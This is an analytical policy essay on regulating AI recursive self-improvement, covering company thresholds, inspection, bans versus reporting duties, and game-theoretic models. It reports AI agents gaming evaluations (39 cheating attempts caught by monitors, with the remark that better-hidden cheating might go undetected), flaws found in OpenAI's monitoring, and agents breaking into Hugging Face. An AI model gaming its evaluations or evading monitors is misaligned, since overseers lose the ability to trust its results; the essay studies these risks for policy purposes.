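OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this idea through two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. High is meant as the earlier milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the safety work it will need at Critical. The danger at Critical is that new risks might emerge too fast for people to identify.

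In cybersecurity, though, the danger came before full RSI. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for its hacking ability in *Path to Astra*, the first model it had placed at that level. Eight days later, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today". By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A ban on full RSI would have given no warning of Astra's hacking ability or the break-in.

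A breach of the ban could still give warning of other dangers. In 18 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers described automated AI research as amplifying other risks. If they are right, people who learned of a breach would have reason to expect those other dangers sooner, but they would not know which to expect first.

### An event or a drift

The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to arrive through many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough. A researcher at a leading company similarly told Field and colleagues that people wrongly imagined that "one day somebody will try it and get it working".

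OpenAI's definition of Critical illustrates how hard it is to turn a drift into an event. One way for a model to qualify is to bring about a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That would be about four weeks instead of 20, and the pace would have to be sustainable for several months. If "several months" means 13 weeks, then by the time OpenAI could confirm the crossing it would have made

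$$\frac{13}{4} \times 20 = 65$$

weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. The alarm would sound after well over a year's worth of improvement had already happened.

OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". But models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how much more a model would have to do to qualify.

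A numerical threshold would give the crossing a date. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company proposed shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words (strictly, fragments of words), it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would presumably miss a better scaffold too. Outsiders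 can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Legislators could get a date more simply by drawing the line at a company's decision to let an AI start training runs, or choose what goes into its successor, without a person's approval. The company gives that permission on a particular day, even if the AI's ability grew gradually.

The event also has to be rare. Suppose that danger is close in one month out of every 100. Companies would break a rule against all memory edits every month, so a breach would tell nobody anything. Now suppose that a company crosses a narrower line in 90 per cent of the dangerous months and 1 per cent of the safe ones. After a crossing, the chance that danger is close rises from 1 per cent to

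$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 48$$

per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a very broad ban makes a poor alarm.

### The lines companies have drawn for themselves

A model reaches the High threshold when it helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal committee makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold and when it may resume development.

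The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework separated self-improvement from a broader category called model autonomy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, as Astra was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule when it first has to apply it, but a threshold is hard to rely on as a warning if the company can change it just as a model is about to reach it.

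Anthropic has an early-warning threshold and a later one for "dramatic acceleration", which means making roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR's reviewers think the company may have passed at least the early-warning threshold, though Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the pace as of September. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits.

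The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms. That revision extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models.

### Time and authority to act

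Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, the dangerous capabilities would arrive $L$ months after the crossing. If the crossing makes progress $s$ times as fast, outsiders take $d$ months to notice, and a response takes $r$ months, the time to spare is

$$\frac{L}{s} - d - r.$$

With $L = 12$, $s = 2$, $d = 2$ and $r = 6$, the response comes two months too late. If progress hadn't sped up, it would have come with four months to spare. A government that had prepared its response in advance and could act in one month instead of six would have three months to spare even at the faster pace.

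American officials have shown that they can act quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They restricted who could use a model. Ordering a company to stop using a model in its own research would be different, and Congress ought to authorise such orders explicitly. Legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

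In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination, but they didn't ask for a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, compares policy proposals of this kind to fitting a car with more pedals and sensors so that the driver can slow down in a crisis. The comparison is apt whether or not a ban exists.

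### What an inspector could observe

Large training runs are the easiest activity to notice. They fill data centres for weeks, use a lot of electricity, and leave records of the computing power used. In the European Union, developers must already notify the Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. But records of computing power don't show whether a person or an AI designed the run.

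Records that a company compiles itself are also more useful for detecting carelessness than cheating. Anthropic has warned, in a passage quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Hardware verification could help, but governments still have to develop it for this purpose. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

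The use of a new model in internal research is much harder to see from outside. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Inside the company, such use leaves plenty of records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by its research staff. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. For now, the public has only OpenAI's word for these figures. A sharp rise in the planning share would be good evidence that AI had begun to set the research agenda.

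An inspector looking for changes to oversight controls depends on complete logs. In a pilot last summer, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. Until someone has tested the monitoring, a log that shows no changes to the controls is weak evidence that none were made.

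Small fine-tunes use too little computing power to appear in a record of large training runs. An evaluator inside a big company could check a sample of them, but a hobbyist can fine-tune an open model at home, where no evaluator would see it. Memory edits are even harder to monitor, because agents make them constantly and many contain private information. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought that enforcing red lines would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That seems exaggerated for training runs that use as much power as a power station produces, but about right for a rule on what an assistant may write in its notes.

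| What to look for | How to check | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Compute records, and eventually checks on the chips | Notification in the EU above $10^{25}$ operations |
| A new model's use in internal research | Usage logs that embedded evaluators can read | Voluntary access at some companies, and figures the companies publish |
| Changes to oversight controls | Comparison of settings and logs, and tests of the monitoring | A short pilot at OpenAI and METR's access at Anthropic |
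| Small fine-tunes | Spot checks inside large companies | Whatever evaluators happen to sample |
| Memory edits | Tests of how the agent behaves, instead of checks on each edit | Mostly developers' own safety tests |

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most useful checks in the middle of the table need someone inside the company. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But the argument is sound for self-improvement, because a model could help build its successor for months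 before anyone outside the company could test the original model.

Anthropic has gone furthest. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. The team is six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR may then say in general terms what it removed and whether it agreed. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

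Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has a problem with independence. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That standard is surely right for anyone whose findings could halt a company's main project.

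OpenAI's terms have been more restrictive. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the summer pilot, and both had an escort on site. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only category tracked in the company's safety report on GPT-5.5 that had no outside evaluator.

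Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors omits the important fact that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas an AI company can presumably stop inviting evaluators in. If a ban depended on embedded evaluators, they would need a legal right to be there and a duty to tell the regulator what they found. The legislation Amodei proposes would partly meet these needs.

### A ban or a duty to report

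A law could require companies to report all these events without forbidding any of them. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards RSI, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. California's frontier AI law already requires developers to report some serious incidents.

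For early warning, regular reports have a large advantage over a ban, because they can show a drift. If AI set 2 per cent of a company's research agenda in one quarter, 5 per cent in the next and 12 per cent in the one after, a regulator would see the trend long before it reached any line. Under a ban that every company obeyed, the regulator would see nothing. No company would have let an AI set the agenda, so nobody would know whether an AI could. The alarm would sound only when somebody broke the law, and that company would have the strongest reason to keep quiet. (Khanna's bill partly avoids this, because a company would have to ask an agency for approval, and the request would itself be a warning.)

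A ban also makes hiding more profitable. Suppose that a company cares only about money, that hiding a crossing would save it $G$, and that inspectors would catch it with probability $p$. To deter it, the penalty $F$ has to satisfy

$$F > \frac{G}{p}.$$

If reporting a crossing costs a company \$50 million in extra scrutiny and inspectors catch one in five companies that hide one, a penalty of just over \$250 million is enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding. If admitting the crossing means stopping work and losing \$5 billion, the penalty has to exceed \$25 billion. Prison terms like those in the American bills would help, since executives can't pass them on to shareholders. Leaks would help too, and some of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study expected insiders to reveal important milestones even if their employers wanted secrecy. Still, a ban needs much better inspection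 than a reporting law does.

Reporting alone doesn't require anyone to act, whereas a ban settles the response in advance. METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and no law attached any consequence to that finding. If harm could come within weeks of a company crossing the line, a regulator who had to read the report, consult the company and then ask for new powers would be too late.

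But the law would have to specify exactly what must stop. In August, OpenAI restricted research on Astra after finding preliminary evidence of its hacking ability. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that fall, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction achieved its purpose of containing one model, but it would have done very little to slow research.

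Reporting is therefore better for gradual changes that nobody yet knows how to judge, such as the share of research that AI performs or the use of new models in research. A ban works better when it covers a rare act with a clear date that evaluators on the inside could confirm, such as letting an AI alter its own oversight controls or start training its successor without a person's approval. A ban also works better when it binds every leading developer.

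Reporting and pausing can also work together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. But once a report can trigger a stop, developers again have a reason to hide what they find. Legislators could weaken that incentive by punishing concealment far more heavily than the breach itself. For example, a company that reported a breach within a few days might lose a month's work, while one that hid it could lose its licence to train large models.

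## The benign progress a ban would cost

How much benign progress a ban would block depends mostly on its wording. A rule that only stopped AI systems from changing their own oversight controls would block very little, but a rule against every lasting change a system makes to itself would take away products that people use now. The table compares these two rules with two rules about AI research.

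| Rule | What would stop now | Who would bear the loss | Size and certainty of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persistent self-modification of any kind | Assistants that choose what to remember, spam filters and medical devices that retrain themselves, coding agents that save their own tools, and most research on such systems | Ordinary users, hospitals, small software firms, researchers | Large and nearly certain, because products already in use would have to change |
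| No AI-assisted capability research | AI-written training code, AI-made training data, automated search for better algorithms | AI companies, then everybody who would have used cheaper or better models | Probably large, but uncertain: a year's progress might take 15 to 31 months |
| No full RSI | Almost nothing | A few start-ups now, and possibly patients and consumers later | Close to zero today, and impossible to estimate for later years |
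| No system altering its own oversight controls | Agents that can edit their own safety checks or widen their own access | Developers who have to move the checks, and staff who have to confirm changes | Small and fairly certain |

### What would stop first

People could avoid some of the loss under the first rule by deciding on each change themselves, since it then wouldn't be self-modification. A user could press a button to save a note in an assistant's memory, and an engineer could read a tool that a coding agent had written and install it by hand. But the interruptions would soon become tiresome, and a hospital could hardly have someone approve every adjustment to a sepsis alarm.

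The second rule would slow the development of new models. METR's assessment implies that AI makes Anthropic's research roughly 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, progress that now takes a year would take about 20 months without AI. The table's range of 15 to 31 months comes from METR's range for the overall acceleration, assuming AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed across that range.

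Customers might also pay more. Training algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, so a training run that cost \$100 million would cost about \$33 million a year later. If AI speeds up this kind of progress by a factor of 1.7 as well, the cost in millions of dollars falls to

$$\frac{100}{3^{1.7}} \approx 15.$$

The difference would matter most to universities and smaller firms. The estimate is generous, because a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress, and individual contributions such as AlphaEvolve's are much smaller.

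The third rule would mainly hurt a few start-ups today. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, mentions one called Recursive, whose whole business depends on the work this rule would ban. As an ordinary user, he also asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, then made improvements when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. Students could easily do the same as an exercise, so the rule should apply only when an AI builds something at least as capable as itself.

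Under the fourth rule, developers would mainly have to move their safety checks. Some safety researchers test whether a model will disable its monitor, and they would need permission to keep running these tests in sealed environments.

All these estimates would rise if the law's definitions were loose. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill by Sanders and Casar has this problem because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

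### Medicine and science

The largest benefits a ban might prevent are medical. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects it to produce more drug candidates, with larger effects and better safety, including some for diseases nobody has treated successfully. These are forecasts by the head of a company that sells AI, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit requires better models than today's.

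In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using the current ones. She thinks those alone could transform science and medicine. None of the four rules would stop a biologist from using a model to design a protein.

A delay in better models also needn't delay medicine by the same amount. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and warns that AI could overload the system. If regulators already had more candidates than they could handle, a thousand more arriving a year early would mostly wait in the queue. But if regulators had spare capacity, finding a drug a year later would delay its approval by a year. Reforms that shortened the process by a year would make up for that delay, though patients would benefit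 more from the reforms without the delay. Some waiting is unavoidable in any case, because more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage that Conitzer quotes.

### When AI does the safety research

A ban could also slow AI safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this research AI can already do. They had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, ways a model departs from what its developers intend. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to whatever the user believes) and compliance with prompts that disguise a harmful request.

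For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit the code to a monitoring model. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights) for about half an hour on one chip.

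A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved on each:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that rose from 0.5 to 0.8 would have closed 60 per cent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling at one test and neglecting another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

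The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, all with published work on at least one of the ten failures, each spent up to eight hours proposing methods of their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about \$4 an hour, against \$150 for a researcher. In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

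The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20 per cent. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

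In the last experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, helped to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent.

All of this depends on having a test, and a new or rare failure might not have one. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A model that hid its cheating more carefully might have gone undetected. The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later, narrower title is more accurate.

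Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research that is hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the research, its results may look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

The first rule would have forbidden the study as it was run, because the agents kept memory files and posted their findings to a shared forum. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though they ran each version only once. The two narrowest rules would have allowed the study, since people chose the failures and the tests, and the agents had no power over their monitor. Under a ban on AI-assisted capability research, whether the study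 was allowed would depend on the exemption for safety.

### Can anyone police a safety exemption?

One of the ten failures was making claims that a source doesn't support, and a model that stops doing this is both safer and a better research assistant. The code Anthropic has published for its automated researchers can also serve both purposes. Someone who replaced its safety tests with programming tests would have much of what they needed for automated capability research.

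Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may need such methods if models become more capable than humans, but a company could use the same methods to get more out of its strongest model. An exemption for safety research could also allow a recursive loop, since *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated safety researchers will help automate more safety research.

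An inspector couldn't decide which work was exempt by asking about motives, because a company would label as much of its work as possible "safety". Measuring the results is a bit more promising. The evaluator in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study rejected methods that made a model less capable, and a law could also deny the exemption to work that made a model significantly more capable. That would exclude some good safety work, and it would miss gains in any skill the tests didn't cover.

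Limiting scale would be easier to enforce. A law could exempt experiments on small models with little computing power, and require approval before a company used the resulting method on a frontier model. An embedded evaluator could check both conditions. Under this law, most of the study would have been exempt, but the experiment with Opus 4.8 would have needed permission. Somebody would still have to decide case by case whether to approve a method for a frontier model.

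### Progress lost and progress delayed

A ban would mostly delay this progress. If Congress lifted it after two years, companies could still build the cheaper models and discover the drugs, though too late for some patients. A permanent ban on full RSI would also prevent any discoveries that only a self-improving system could make.

Supporters of slower progress reply that the extra time would be valuable. Amodei thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He doesn't think this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study. In 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

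A rough calculation shows how much the time would have to achieve. Suppose a year's delay costs one year of AI's benefits and lowers the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by $\Delta p$, and that a catastrophe would destroy $N$ years of those benefits. The delay is worth its cost if

$$\Delta p \times N > 1.$$

With $N = 50$, a year's delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The true threshold is lower, because a catastrophe would destroy much besides the benefits of AI. But nobody knows whether the delay would reduce the risk by 2 points, 10 points or not at all.

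How much benign progress a ban would prevent depends largely on what companies do instead. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that temporarily limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall, because people and chips could move to spreading existing AI through the economy and improving safeguards. They want the government to give companies incentives to make that move. Incentives would be necessary because companies may not make it on their own. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the computing power this freed went to its other models. A ban that also stopped automated safety research would waste part of the time it gained.

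### If others carry on

A company that stops alone may mostly hurt itself. Rodriguez notes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google's Logan Kilpatrick, meanwhile, said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A national law would bind both companies, but not their foreign rivals.

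Whether it makes sense for one country to stop while another continues depends on whether the dangers add up. Conitzer models this as a game in which two parties each decide whether to start RSI. A party that starts gains 1, and each RSI process does expected damage $r$ to both parties. If the damage adds up and both start, each gets $1 - 2r$. If only one starts, it gets $1 - r$ and the other gets $-r$. If neither starts, both get 0.

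Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which RSI is either disastrous or harmless no matter who starts it, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no risk, so each party gets $1 - r$ if both start. The table gives the payoffs to one party.

| Do the risks add up? | $r$ | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
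| Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| Yes | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start and both lose |
| Yes | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |
| No | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Both start or neither does |

The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party is 1/4 better off if it starts, whatever the other does, so both start and get −1/2 when they could have had 0. The last row is a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for both but only if each trusts the other. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn down both homes, so a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting candles gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests people might come to light such candles out of habit, after years of safely lighting smaller ones.

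In the game, a ban in one country can leave that country better or worse off. In the second row, if the other country continues, the country with the ban ends up 1/4 worse off and its rival 3/4 better off. In the third row, the country is better off with the ban even if its rival ignores it. In the last row, it gives up its whole gain of 1 without reducing the danger. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process added half as much risk as the first, a country would benefit from banning alone only if $r$ were above 2. The game also assumes that both parties face the same $r$, but real governments disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it small will want to start regardless of what the other does.

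### Amodei's case against a halt, and the case for an agreement

Amodei objects to a halt partly because he doesn't think the risk is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He believes developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. In Conitzer's terms, $r$ depends on who starts RSI and how carefully they do it. If the careful developers stopped and the careless ones carried on, the world might lose many of the benefits and keep most of the danger. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

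thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes in safe development, or why Anthropic would realise in time if he were wrong. He also thinks that the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei allows, so that it could afford to slow down more. To protect that lead, Amodei wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

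China may not be racing towards RSI. Interviewees familiar with Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that many people there doubt an intelligence explosion will happen, and a professor from China said the country's companies were mainly interested in applications. These are the impressions of a few people in 2025, but if they still hold, American companies are mostly racing each other, and an American law could stop that race.

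An international agreement would need different provisions depending on whether the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by secretly breaking the agreement, so it needs inspections and penalties that outweigh the gain. In the Stag Hunt, neither party gains by cheating as long as it expects the other to comply, so inspections mainly need to reassure each that the other is complying. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has floated a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company really wants this. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the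 United States to seek international agreements while using export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that accusation harder to rebut. But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline wouldn't limit research, but telling each other about accidents would give the two governments a better chance of agreeing on how large the danger is.
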